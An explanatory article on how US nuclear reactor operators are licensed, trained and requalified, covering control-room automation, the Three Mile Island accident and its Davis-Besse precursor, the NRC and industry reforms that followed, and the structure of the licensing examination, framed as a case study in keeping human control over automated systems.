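# Licensing and Simulator Requalification of Nuclear Reactor Operators as a Way to Keep Human Control

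## How a reactor control room divides work between automation and people

A nuclear reactor operator holds an individual government license to work the controls of a reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licenses separately from the plants' licenses. To keep their licenses, operators must keep training and passing tests, some of them in a simulator that replicates their plant's control room. Much of this system took its present shape after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

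Machines already do a reactor operator's job most of the time. At steady power, automatic systems keep the reactor at its intended operating conditions. If something goes badly wrong, other automatic systems shut the reactor down and start the emergency pumps, often before anyone in the control room has worked out what happened. US rules still require licensed people who can take over, largely because of how the reactor works.

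### Heat, steam and the chain reaction

The commonest type of power reactor in the United States is the pressurized water reactor. Uranium atoms in its fuel split and release heat and neutrons, and those neutrons split further atoms. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on one manufacturer's version, describes two separate circuits of water that carry the heat away. Pumps drive the water of the primary circuit through the core, where it gets hotter than 500°F. It doesn't boil, because an electrically heated tank, the pressurizer, keeps it at very high pressure. This hot water then runs through U-shaped tubes inside the steam generators and heats the water of the secondary circuit on the other side of the tube walls. The secondary water does boil, and its steam turns the turbine. Keeping the circuits apart keeps most of the radioactive material away from the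 turbine. (The other US type, the boiling water reactor, makes its steam in the reactor vessel itself.)

Control rods, boric acid and steam flow govern the reactor's power. The rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the chain reaction and pulling them out speeds it up. Boric acid dissolved in the primary water also absorbs neutrons, and operators can add or dilute it, though this works more slowly than moving the rods. When the turbine draws more steam, the primary water returns to the core cooler and denser, and at normal operating temperatures denser water tends to speed up the chain reaction. The power of a reactor of this kind therefore tends to rise and fall with the steam the turbine draws, and its designers use this tendency.

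### Scram and decay heat

A scram is the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. In the Westinghouse design, electrical power holds the control rods up, and when that power is cut, they fall into the core under their own weight. Engineers at these plants usually call a scram a reactor trip. Either the automatic system or a person at the control board can start one.

A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat because fission leaves unstable fragments that keep decaying regardless of the control rods' position. At shutdown, this decay heat is between 6.5% and 7% of the reactor's previous operating power. It falls to about 1.5% after an hour and about 0.4% after a day. Some references round these figures upward. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, for example, gives about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day.

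These small percentages amount to a lot of heat. *The embers of fission …*, a page on the French physics site La Radioactivité, gives the example of a reactor that supplies 900 megawatts of electricity. One second after shutdown, it still produces 190 megawatts of heat, enough to bring half a tonne of cold water to the boil every second. A day later, by the lower of the two figures above, it gives off roughly 11 megawatts.

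A reactor is safe only when the chain reaction has stopped and there is a working way to remove heat. Cooling has to continue for days and then weeks, and if it fails soon after a shutdown, the fuel can suffer severe damage within hours. Keeping people able to shut down a reactor therefore includes keeping them able to cool it afterward.

### Three layers of automation

A Westinghouse plant's control room has at least three kinds of automation, which do different jobs and leave people with different roles.

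Ordinary control loops do the routine work of moving the control rods to hold the primary water at a programmed average temperature, running heaters and sprays to hold its pressure, and adjusting the feedwater to keep the steam generators at the right level. According to the NRC, they can follow load changes of 5% a minute, or a sudden step of 10%, without causing a scram when the reactor is between 15% and 100% of full power. An operator who wants more electricity sets a load and a rate of change on the turbine's controls. The turbine takes more steam, the primary water cools a little, and the rod control system withdraws rods until the temperature is back on its program.

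The protection system is a separate set of equipment that scrams the reactor when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* uses pressure as an example. Normal pressure in the primary circuit is 2,235 pounds per square inch, and four independent channels measure it. When a channel reads above 2,385 (plants set their own limits), an electronic switch in that channel turns off. When any two of the four switches are off, the logic cuts the supply to the coils that hold the trip breakers closed, the breakers open, and the rods fall. Because a trip requires two channels, one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown. The two breakers are in series, each with its own logic, and opening either one drops the rods. If the protection system loses power, it goes to a safe state, or at least one that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

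The designers also kept the protection system independent of the control loops. Some control loops use measurements from the protection channels, but an isolating amplifier lets the signal pass only one way, so a short circuit on the control side can't disable the scram. If a failed protection sensor causes a plant disturbance, the protection system can still respond even if another independent failure occurs.

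A third set of signals, called safety injection, starts emergency cooling. The equipment that triggers scrams also generates these signals, but the response is much more elaborate. Either low pressure in the primary circuit or high pressure inside the containment building, the strong structure around the reactor, can trigger it. According to the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the signal scrams the reactor if it is still running, starts several sets of pumps that inject borated water, sends backup feedwater to the steam generators, closes off most of the pipes that leave the containment, and starts the emergency diesel generators whether or not the plant has lost outside power.

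By design, operators can start this sequence more easily than they can stop it. An operator can start safety injection by hand at any time, from either of two places on the main control board, but nobody can interrupt it until a timer runs out, usually after 45 to 60 seconds. The lockout keeps a hasty operator from cancelling a valid response. It also prevents an interruption partway through the starting sequence, which could leave some systems wrongly lined up. Once the timer runs out, an operator can press a reset button, which removes only the start signal. The pumps keep running until someone stops them.

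Reset also blocks any further automatic start of safety injection until an operator starts the system by hand or the crew recloses the trip breakers. If a second leak opens during recovery, a person has to notice it and push the button. The design lets the crew stop almost nothing in the first minute of an accident, but soon afterward it relies entirely on them to restart injection. The first-minute lockout also offers no protection against a mistaken decision ten minutes later, which is roughly the kind of mistake operators made in 1979 when they cut back emergency cooling that the core needed.

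### What is left to people

Startup is the clearest example of work that operators still do by hand. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, an older training text, describes how the crew warms the plant with heat from the coolant pumps, calculates how much boron the water should contain for the chain reaction to begin at a chosen rod height, adjusts the boron, and then withdraws the control rods by hand until the reaction sustains itself. If the reaction sustains itself while the rods are too deep in the core, they reinsert every control rod, recalculate, add boron and start again. The reactor operator holds power at about 1% while a main feedwater pump warms up. Someone else may be feeding the steam generators by hand through small bypass valves, and the two have to coordinate because a change in feedwater or steam disturbs the reactor. Operators also switch off certain low-power scram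 limits by hand as power rises past them. They switch the rods and the steam generator levels to automatic control only at about 15% power.

Above that point, the crew makes the decisions and automatic systems make the adjustments. The crew chooses the load and how fast to approach it, and starts extra pumps as power rises. They recalibrate the power instruments against a measured heat balance at about 50%, 70% and 100% power, and dilute the boron to compensate for xenon and samarium, fission products that absorb neutrons and build up in the fuel.

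The tasks that automation leaves to people are the ones they have the least chance to practice on the job. A large plant spends most of its life at or near full power. In the United States, a reactor typically goes 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and because several crews rotate, an operator can easily wait years between startups at the real controls. Serious emergencies are even rarer, and many operators will never see one.

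Diagnosis is the least mechanical of these tasks. Low pressure in the primary circuit can mean that the circuit is leaking, or that a steam pipe has broken, which chills the primary water and makes it shrink. Both can set off the same safety injection signal, and the equipment first responds in much the same way, but the crew's next steps should differ. If a steam pipe has broken, they need to find the affected steam generator and isolate it. If the primary circuit is leaking, they need to keep the core covered, possibly for a long time. The tank that supplies the emergency pumps will eventually run low, and the pumps must then draw on water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. At many plants, people carry out part of that changeover.

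Crews work from written emergency operating procedures, and much of the skill lies in choosing the right one, noticing when the plant isn't responding as expected, and moving to another. To complete the recovery, they stop equipment that is no longer needed, realign valves and bring the plant to stable cooling. Software could in principle do more of this work, and in some newer designs it does. In most plants operating today, the automatic systems give the crew time to do it.

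### The crew, the licenses and the company

*Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the federal rules on operators, provides for two kinds of individual license. This paragraph follows the text in force in July 2026, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An operator, commonly called a reactor operator, may manipulate the controls. A senior operator, usually called a senior reactor operator, may also direct the licensed work of others. Students and trainees may handle the controls without a license, but only under the direction and in the presence of someone who has one.

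"Controls" here means apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. A worker who opens a cooling-water valve out in the plant isn't operating "the controls" in this sense, even if the removal of decay heat depends on that valve. Licensing is tied more closely to control of the chain reaction than to cooling, and the crew's chain of command is responsible for the rest.

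In a typical US control room, one reactor operator monitors the reactor panel and another handles the turbine and feedwater side. A senior reactor operator supervises them, and in an emergency reads the procedure aloud and directs each step. The supervisor reports to a shift manager, also a senior reactor operator, who is responsible for the whole plant. A shift technical advisor with an engineering background gives the crew a second assessment of the situation. Equipment operators, who don't need NRC licenses, work pumps and valves around the site as directed by the control room crew.

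The operating company, or "facility licensee" in Part 55, holds the plant's license and employs the operators, trains them, and certifies that they are ready. People cannot get an operator's license on their own, because the company has to request the examination and show that it needs them for a job. Responsibility is therefore split among the operator, who can lose a license, the company, which can lose the much more valuable plant license, and the regulator, which judges both.

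The regulations surrounding these rules are changing quickly. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) lists eight parts that the rewrite would amend. The list doesn't include Part 55, but it does include Part 53, a new framework under which licensed reactors fall outside the scope of Part 55. The NRC's chairman was aiming for a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

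### What "retained human control" means

Meaningful human control of a reactor requires people who have shown they can do the work, regular practice that keeps them able to do it, and equipment that lets them act when the automation fails or does the wrong thing. Without these, a person sitting at a screen may have formal authority over a machine they couldn't run.

None of these makes up for the lack of another. An operator who passed a hard examination fifteen years ago and has only watched a steady plant since may be of little use in an emergency. A well-drilled crew can't help much either if the only way to start a pump runs through the computer that has just failed. Regulation also treats the parts separately. The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* has separate sections for examinations, simulators and requalification, the repeated training and testing of people who already hold a license.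 The displays and hand controls in the plant come mostly under the rules for plant design.

Operator skill, simulators and hand controls all cost money every year, and in most years nothing happens that would prove the spending worthwhile. Skills fade, simulators gradually stop matching the plants they copy, and designers of new control rooms see hand controls as clutter. How are all three maintained when machines do the routine work, how much does that cost, and could the same be done for other functions that people are now handing over to AI?

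## The Three Mile Island accident and the rules it produced

The accident that led to most of these rules began at about 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, was running at 97% power. Four hours later about half of its core had melted, even though the reactor had shut down within seconds and the emergency pumps had started automatically. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident from instrument records and the crew's testimony.

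### The morning of March 28

Babcock & Wilcox, a competitor of Westinghouse, had designed the reactor. Like Westinghouse's reactors, it was a pressurized water reactor, but its steam generators held relatively little water, so a loss of feedwater disturbed the primary circuit very quickly.

Workers had spent much of the night trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. About half a minute after 4:00 a.m., the feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down automatically. The primary water warmed and expanded, which raised its pressure. After three seconds, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off steam, as designed. At eight seconds, the protection system scrammed the reactor. The pressure dropped, and the relief valve should have closed at about 13 seconds, but it stuck open and the primary circuit began to lose water through it.

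A light on the control panel then went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the designers had wired the light to the electrical signal going to the valve, so it went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had shut.

A second fault mattered less. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but someone had earlier left a valve closed on each of the two lines to the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed this. A maintenance tag hung over one of them, and nobody has explained why the crew missed the other. Craig Faust, one of the two reactor operators on duty, found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, except that it distracted everyone.

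At two minutes, low pressure triggered the emergency injection system, and two large pumps began pushing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary circuit. This was the right response to a leak, but the crew was watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising fast. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the other reactor operator, Edward Frederick, shut one down and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute, so more water was now leaving the circuit than entering it.

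A minute later the water in the primary circuit began to boil. Pockets of steam formed and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge reading rose even as the total amount of water fell. The plant had no instrument that showed the water level in the reactor vessel itself.

For about an hour the four main coolant pumps kept the core cool by moving a mixture of water and steam through it. The pumps shook harder as the steam increased, and the crew, afraid of wrecking them, shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The steam and water then separated, and soon after 6:00 the top of the core was out of the water. The fuel overheated, and its metal cladding reacted with the steam, producing hydrogen.

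At 6:22 the crew stopped the leak, two hours and 22 minutes after it began, by closing the block valve, a backup on the same line as the stuck valve. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Frederick credited a supervisor who had come in for the next shift. Almost another hour passed before the crew turned injection back up, and much of the damage happened during that time. They did not get a main coolant pump running steadily again until 7:50 that evening.

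The containment held nearly all of the radioactive material. The NRC has estimated the average extra dose to the roughly two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, less than the dose from a chest X-ray.

### Why a licensed crew turned off the water

Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the rising pressurizer level had convinced him that too much water was being injected and that the system would soon "go solid," meaning that water would fill the pressurizer completely. Normally a cushion of steam at the top of that tank absorbs changes in pressure. Without it, small changes in temperature or flow can produce large pressure swings, which might damage pipes or valves. Instructors had firmly taught the operators to avoid going solid, but not that a leak at the top of the pressurizer could make the level rise.

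The written procedures had the same gap. Emergency procedures at the time were organized by event, so a crew had to decide what kind of accident they were in before they could follow the steps for it. The procedure for a loss of coolant listed falling pressure and falling pressurizer level as symptoms. The Three Mile Island crew saw falling pressure but rising level, which matched none of the accidents they had learned to expect.

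Other clues were available, but they were easy to explain away or hard to see. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, which should have suggested that steam was passing through it. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks, so the crew discounted the readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the valve's discharge were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms eventually ran more than two and a half hours behind.

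The operators had not rehearsed anything like this. They trained on a Babcock & Wilcox simulator in Virginia that, according to the Kemeny Commission, could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure. Training on it would have strengthened the belief that level and pressure always move together.

The commission found that the plant's training met NRC standards and that its candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. Passing those examinations therefore didn't show that an operator could recognize this leak. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later compared eight investigations of the accident. Their report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), says that most of the investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. It adds that the NRC had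 known of many of these deficiencies for some time and had considered most of them unimportant.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, a crew at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor had gone through nearly the same events. On September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a false signal in a control system began to close a feedwater valve, and one steam generator lost its water. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977), the pressurizer's relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. An operator scrammed the reactor by hand. Within six minutes the primary water had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. The crew cut back emergency injection because of that level, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did.

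The operators at Davis-Besse realized after 20 to 25 minutes that the valve was open, and closed the block valve. By then the pressure had dropped from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch. The core was not damaged, partly because of the quick diagnosis and partly because of luck. The plant was new and running at only about 9% power, so it had at most about a tenth of the decay heat that the crew at Three Mile Island would face.

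Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later wrote about both events in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, which argues that the Three Mile Island operators followed their training. The Davis-Besse record supports this. Two crews at different companies faced the same misleading gauge and made the same decision within minutes, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation.

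Some people did understand what had happened. Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had looked into the event, proposed in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer instructions on when to stop injection. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in a memorandum that the same error at full power could well uncover the core. Other staff worried that leaving the pumps on would fill the system completely with water, and asked another department to settle the question. That department treated the request as routine. When the accident began at Three Mile Island, 13 months after Dunn's memorandum, the operators there had still received no new instructions.

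The regulator did little better. The NRC listed the event in a notice under the heading "valve malfunctions," which was true but hid the more important fact that the crew had turned off cooling. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept raising concerns about Davis-Besse and finally took them to two of the agency's commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

A more general warning had come in 1975, when the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, an early attempt to calculate the odds of different accidents. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind Three Mile Island.

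### Remove the human, or train the human?

The Kemeny Commission concluded that Three Mile Island would have been a relatively minor incident if the crew had left the emergency cooling pumps on through the early stages. Taken by itself, this is a good argument for keeping people away from the controls, or at least for a lock that stops them from cancelling an automatic response.

The rest of the morning weakens that argument. The automatic systems could not detect that the relief valve had stuck open or close the block valve, so a person had to do both. A person also had to find and open the emergency feedwater valves, which other people had left closed. A plant without operators would still have maintenance workers, but nobody in the control room to catch their mistakes.

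The automation also had flaws. The containment sealed itself only when the pressure inside rose, which took nearly four hours. Meanwhile, pumps that had started automatically moved some 8,000 gallons of water from the containment to a neighboring building, until an operator switched them off. The relief valve had opened because Babcock & Wilcox set it to open at 2,255 pounds per square inch, before the scram at 2,355, so that the plant could keep running through small disturbances. Within weeks the NRC had the company's other plants reverse the order, with the scram at 2,300 and the valve at 2,450, so that a reactor would shut down before it needed the valve.

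Closing the block valve also helped a great deal, even though it came late. The NRC's special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, estimated in 1980 that a substantial amount of fuel would have melted if the valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes. Inspections inside the vessel a few years later showed that much of the fuel had melted anyway, so the margin was even thinner than Rogovin's team thought.

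Relying on training has a different weakness, since these operators' training contributed to their error. More hours on the same simulator, with the same lessons about keeping the pressurizer from filling with water, would probably have made them quicker to turn off the pumps. They needed to know that pressurizer level can't be trusted when the primary water is near boiling. Kelly and Dunn knew this, but their company didn't pass it on. Training can only be as good as the analysis behind it, and somebody has to keep correcting that analysis as plants report unexpected events.

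The NRC's first response drew on both readings. In a bulletin of April 5, 1979, it told plants of this type that once low pressure had started injection, crews had to leave it on until measurements met set conditions, including that the primary water be at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still stop injection, but no longer on the basis of a single gauge. When Frederick cut the flow at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer was nearly full but the water was close to boiling, so under the new instruction the pumps would have stayed on.

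### The action plan

Before 1979 the NRC had tried to regulate "power plants not people," a phrase that Longstreth and colleagues quote. After the accident, the agency compiled a long list of changes, and in November 1980 it set out the approved ones in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737). Several of them address specific failures from the morning of the accident.

| Problem in 1979 | What the NRC required |
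|---|---|
| The relief valve's light followed the electrical signal | An indicator that senses the position of the valve itself |
| The crew couldn't tell that the primary water was boiling | A meter showing how far the water is below boiling, and better instruments for detecting an uncovered core |
| The crew missed the closed emergency feedwater valves | An indicator of the flow that actually reaches each steam generator |
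| The containment sealed itself hours late | Automatic sealing on more than one kind of signal |
| Nobody told operators about Davis-Besse | A procedure at each plant for passing on lessons from other plants |
| A candidate could fail the emergency section of the examination and still pass overall | A minimum score on every section |

The largest change was to the emergency procedures. Under the old ones, a wrong diagnosis led the crew to the wrong steps. The new symptom-based procedures let operators protect the core before they know what has broken. In outline, the Westinghouse version, which many plants adopted, has the crew check after a scram that the automatic systems have done their jobs, then look for the cause and follow a recovery procedure if they find one. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking six "critical safety functions" in a fixed order: shutdown of the chain reaction, core cooling,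 heat removal through the steam generators, the strength of the reactor vessel, the containment, and the amount of water in the primary circuit. Each function has a short decision tree based on instrument readings. If the tree for core cooling shows a severe threat, the crew leaves the current procedure and starts the one that restores cooling, whatever caused the problem.

If a crew at Three Mile Island had been using these procedures, they would have had to keep injecting water even if they believed the relief valve was closed, because the conditions for stopping include a safe margin below boiling and a stable or rising pressure. The procedures make the consequences of a wrong guess much smaller, but they still require judgment and working instruments.

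The shift technical advisor was a quicker fix for the same weakness. During the 1979 accident, everyone in the control room was busy with pumps and alarms, and nobody was assigned to check whether the readings made sense together. From the beginning of 1980, the NRC required every plant to have an advisor available to each shift, no more than about ten minutes from the control room. The NRC at first meant the position to be temporary, until supervisors were better qualified and control rooms easier to read, but it lasted. In 1985 the agency decided that a suitably educated senior reactor operator could fill both roles. Combining them saves a salary, but it may also make the second opinion less independent, since the advisor is then part of the crew whose diagnosis needs checking.

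Companies also had to review their control rooms against what was known about human perception and error. Teams of engineers and psychologists looked for gauges that could not be seen from their switches, labels that people misread, and alarms that did not show which were most important. Each plant had to install a display that shows the most important safety readings together. Many of the remedies were cheap, such as colored tape and better labels. Moving the panels in a finished plant would have cost far more, so companies usually improved the old layouts instead of replacing them.

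The new requirements came quickly, and the companies complained. In a 1981 survey described by Longstreth and colleagues, plant operators said that the stream of new orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely. The complaint had some merit, since distraction had played a part in the accident itself. The NRC also stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to collect and study operating data, a job nobody had done properly with Davis-Besse. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. The data office and the new procedures were aimed at the causes the investigators had found, though some of the paperwork was less clearly related to them.

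### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission had also urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. They acted partly out of self-interest. The NRC had stopped issuing new operating licenses after the accident, and the companies could see that another accident at any plant might close the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, for this shared risk.

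INPO sends teams to each plant that include experienced staff on loan from other companies. They watch people work, including crews on the simulator, and grade the plant. The grades stay confidential, but the chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. Rees described embarrassment in front of these peers as INPO's main source of power. The assessments also matter financially, because the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account.

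The best-known test of INPO's influence came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep or inattentive on duty. INPO had been criticizing the plant's management for years without much result. After the shutdown, it sent the owner's board of directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left soon afterward. INPO can apply considerable pressure, but a badly run control room was still able to continue despite years of its criticism, until the government stepped in. Because INPO's evaluations are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how often its private criticism has worked.

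INPO also began accrediting training programs. A company examines its own courses, a visiting team checks them, and a board that includes members from outside the industry decides whether to accredit them. The company must renew the accreditation periodically. These reviewers could assess whether the content of operators' training fit the job, whereas before 1979 the NRC had mostly checked whether the company met minimum requirements.

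### Congress, simulators and the 1987 rule

Congress legislated on simulators in section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law on January 7, 1983. The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* (1983), gave the NRC 12 months to require operating tests on simulators and to set requirements for simulator training for license applicants and for requalification, for the NRC's own administration of requalification examinations, and for companies' training programs. The NRC published the main rule, a rewrite of Part 55, on March 25, 1987, more than three years late.

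Before 1987, according to a 2001 NRC notice in the Federal Register, the agency held that time on a simulator was not necessarily equivalent to time at a plant. The industry and the public agreed, few plants had their own simulator, and the technology was uncertain. Three Mile Island could be cited on either side of that debate. The crew had needed practice with a kind of leak that nobody would create on purpose in a real reactor, but they had learned the wrong thing from their simulator.

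The 1987 rule required every operating test to include a walk through the plant and a session on a simulation facility. Either the NRC had to approve the facility, or the company had to certify it as a plant-referenced simulator, a replica of one particular control room. Companies had to test the simulator's performance regularly and report the results. They could have asked the NRC to approve something less than a replica, but eventually every plant with a conventional operating license got its own replica. Applicants for an operator's license also had to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity at the real controls. In 2001, after 14 years of experience with the replicas, the NRC let applicants make these changes on a simulator that matched the plant's latest core.

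A simulator can copy a control room's panels exactly and still get the reactor's physics wrong. Training on a perfect replica of their own control room would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island if the simulator had always moved pressure and water level together. Standards for a simulator's behavior therefore matter at least as much as standards for its appearance.

The new rule also required operators to stand watch regularly to keep an active license. At public meetings in April 1987, NRC staff gave companies the impression that only the legally required minimum crew would earn credit for their watches. That would have discouraged companies from putting extra people on shift, which the agency thought good for safety. But when too many people share a shift, each does too little to stay skilled. As a compromise, the NRC's *Answers to Questions at Public Meetings Regarding Implementation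 of Title 10*, published that November, let companies count extra operators, normally no more than one per required position, if they rotated the duties so that everyone did meaningful work.

The NRC stopped setting requirements for the content of training courses and the qualifications of instructors, and accepted INPO's accreditation instead. The NRC staff, who called the change "precedent-setting," had compared INPO's criteria with their own and judged them equivalent.

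The NRC had covered training programs with a policy statement that endorsed accreditation but bound nobody. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that the 1982 law required more, and in 1990 a federal appeals court agreed. The NRC issued a binding training rule in 1993. Under it, companies have to work out what each job requires, train people for it, test them, and revise the courses based on how trainees later perform at work. A plant can still meet the rule through INPO's accreditation. The industry therefore does most of the teaching and much of the checking, while the NRC decides who gets a license.

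## How a reactor operator earns a license

The NRC has little to do with future operators until near the end of the licensing process. Before its examiners meet a candidate, the operating company has usually trained that person for 18 months to two years and certified that they are ready.

### Getting into the class

A typical candidate has worked at the plant for a few years as an equipment operator. Others learned the trade on the Navy's nuclear ships. Part 55, as shown in the eCFR in July 2026, sets no minimum schooling or years of experience. The company has to show that the candidate met the company's own requirements, which follow industry standards that the NRC accepts. Reactor operator candidates usually need a high school diploma and about three years of power plant work. Engineers with some plant experience can apply directly for a senior license, so a new supervisor may have spent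 less time at the controls than the operators they direct.

A physician examines each candidate before licensing and every two years afterward to look for conditions that could cause errors or interfere with the job. The NRC can still license someone who doesn't meet the medical standard by adding a requirement to the license, such as wearing glasses on duty. If an operator later develops a permanent disqualifying condition, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

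### Training from a list of tasks

Companies build the course by the method that the 1993 training rule requires, which Part 55 calls a "systems approach to training." It has five elements, and the decision that went wrong at Three Mile Island can illustrate them:

1. The company analyzes the job and finds that crews must decide when to cut back emergency injection.
2. It writes a learning objective: with pressure falling and the pressurizer full, the trainee leaves the pumps on until the primary water is safely below boiling.
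3. It designs and teaches lessons and simulator sessions for that objective.
4. Instructors test whether each trainee can do it.
5. The company watches how trained operators perform at work and revises the course.

The method depends heavily on its first step, task analysis. The licensing examination samples a list of knowledge and abilities drawn from the same kind of analysis, so a task the analysts overlook may be missing from both the course and the test. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* stresses this dependence for new designs and advises that the list cover anything important to safe operation, not just the systems that protect the core and containment.

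Trainees also spend about three months on shift as an extra member of a crew. Before applying, each must make the five required changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on its simulator. Suitable exercises include a startup, a shutdown, a change in boron, a power change of at least 10% with the rods in manual, and recovery from a misplaced control rod. A simulator exercise counts only if the trainee follows the procedures and the approved scenario throughout and the simulator works correctly.

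The company then asks the NRC to examine the candidate. If the company has an approved training program and an acceptable simulator, the NRC may accept a certificate of completion in place of a detailed account of the candidate's courses.

### The written examination

*Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021; Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) contains the rules for the examination. The current version, Revision 12, applies to examinations from March 17, 2022.

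| Part | Reactor operator | Senior reactor operator (no earlier license) | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 75 questions | The same 75, plus 25 at senior level | 80% overall; senior candidates also need 70% on the extra 25 |
| Walk-through | 15 tasks, 4 of them administrative | 15 tasks, 5 of them administrative | 80% overall and 60% on the administrative tasks |
| Simulator | Usually two or more scenarios | Usually two or more, including time as supervisor | Passing scores on a set of skills such as diagnosis and use of procedures |

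The written questions are multiple choice, with four possible answers. Part 55 lists 14 subjects for reactor operators, from the physics of the chain reaction to emergency procedures and radiation safety. Senior candidates also answer questions on the plant's license limits, fuel handling, and how to assess a situation and choose the right procedure.

A senior candidate can pass the exam overall with a score on the operator questions that would fail a reactor operator. A candidate who gets 22 of the 25 senior questions right needs only 58 of the 75 operator questions, or 77%, to reach the pass mark of 80 out of 100. According to *CPNPP Comments on Draft Revision 12 of NUREG-1021*, submitted by the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, the previous standards acknowledged that an operator seeking a senior license could score below 80% on the operator part and still pass, though they might need extra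 training.

Revision 12 also ended a separate examination on "generic fundamentals," the physics and engineering common to all plants of a type. Candidates used to take this 50-question test earlier in their training and needed 40 correct answers to pass. The 75-question site examination now includes six questions on reactor theory and thermodynamics. A candidate could get all six wrong and still pass, because passing requires only 60 correct answers.

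NRC staff formally dissented from the change through a process called a differing professional opinion. The agency had begun reviewing the effects of Revision 12 in May 2022, and the dissent led it to expand the review in August 2023 to examine what applicants and working operators know about these fundamentals. The concern seems reasonable, because operators who understand why water boils when its pressure drops can use that knowledge when a gauge reading is misleading.

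### The operating test

NRC examiners conduct the operating test themselves, at the plant and on its simulator. In the walk-through, each candidate performs short tasks alone. Administrative tasks might include checking a calculation or deciding whether someone may enter a radiation area. For equipment in the plant, candidates go to the valve or switch and explain step by step what they would do, without touching it. Some tasks include a fault, so the candidate has to notice that the normal method isn't working and use another.

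For the simulator part, candidates work as a crew. A scenario might start with a routine power reduction. Then a level sensor fails, and someone has to control the feedwater by hand. A leak follows, the automatic scram fails, and the reactor operator has to shut down the reactor manually. The examiners assess each candidate individually, so a weak candidate shouldn't pass just because the crew is strong.

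Each scenario contains critical tasks, such as scramming the reactor after the automatic system fails, that the crew must complete to prevent serious harm to the plant or the public. Examiners compare what each person did with what the task required and record errors as "performance deficiencies."

Under the previous standards, examiners scored each aspect of a candidate's performance on a scale that ran up to 3, largely by counting errors. Candidates normally needed an average above 1.8 in each skill. A couple of small slips of the same kind could lower a score nearly as much as missing a critical task. Revision 12 changed how examiners choose critical tasks and separated critical and significant deficiencies from lesser ones, so that an error's likely consequences count for more. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) says the aim is to bring the grading closer to "safety significance."

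That is probably fairer to a candidate who misreads a label, corrects the mistake and does no harm. The drawback is that the harm from a careless action depends partly on the scenario. Pressing the wrong button may do nothing in one session and disable a pump in another, although the candidate was equally careless both times. Small slips are also much more common than disasters, so they give examiners more evidence.

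Examiners can also fail a candidate whose score would otherwise be a pass if the candidate made an error that had serious safety consequences. The NRC's regional office must get agreement from the operator licensing program office before it notifies the candidate of such a failure, which makes it less likely that one examiner's opinion will decide the result.

### Who passes

Most people who take the examination pass it, and in the 2010s roughly nine in ten did. The high pass rate doesn't mean the examination is easy, because companies decide who takes it. They usually give their own audit examination first and can hold back anyone who does badly.

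A fuller measure would be the share of people starting a license class who earn a license. Part 55 doesn't require companies to publish that number or to say how many trainees drop out. Two plants could have the same pass rate even if one had removed a third of its class before the exam and the other had removed nobody. The pass rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how good the teaching is or how difficult the job is.

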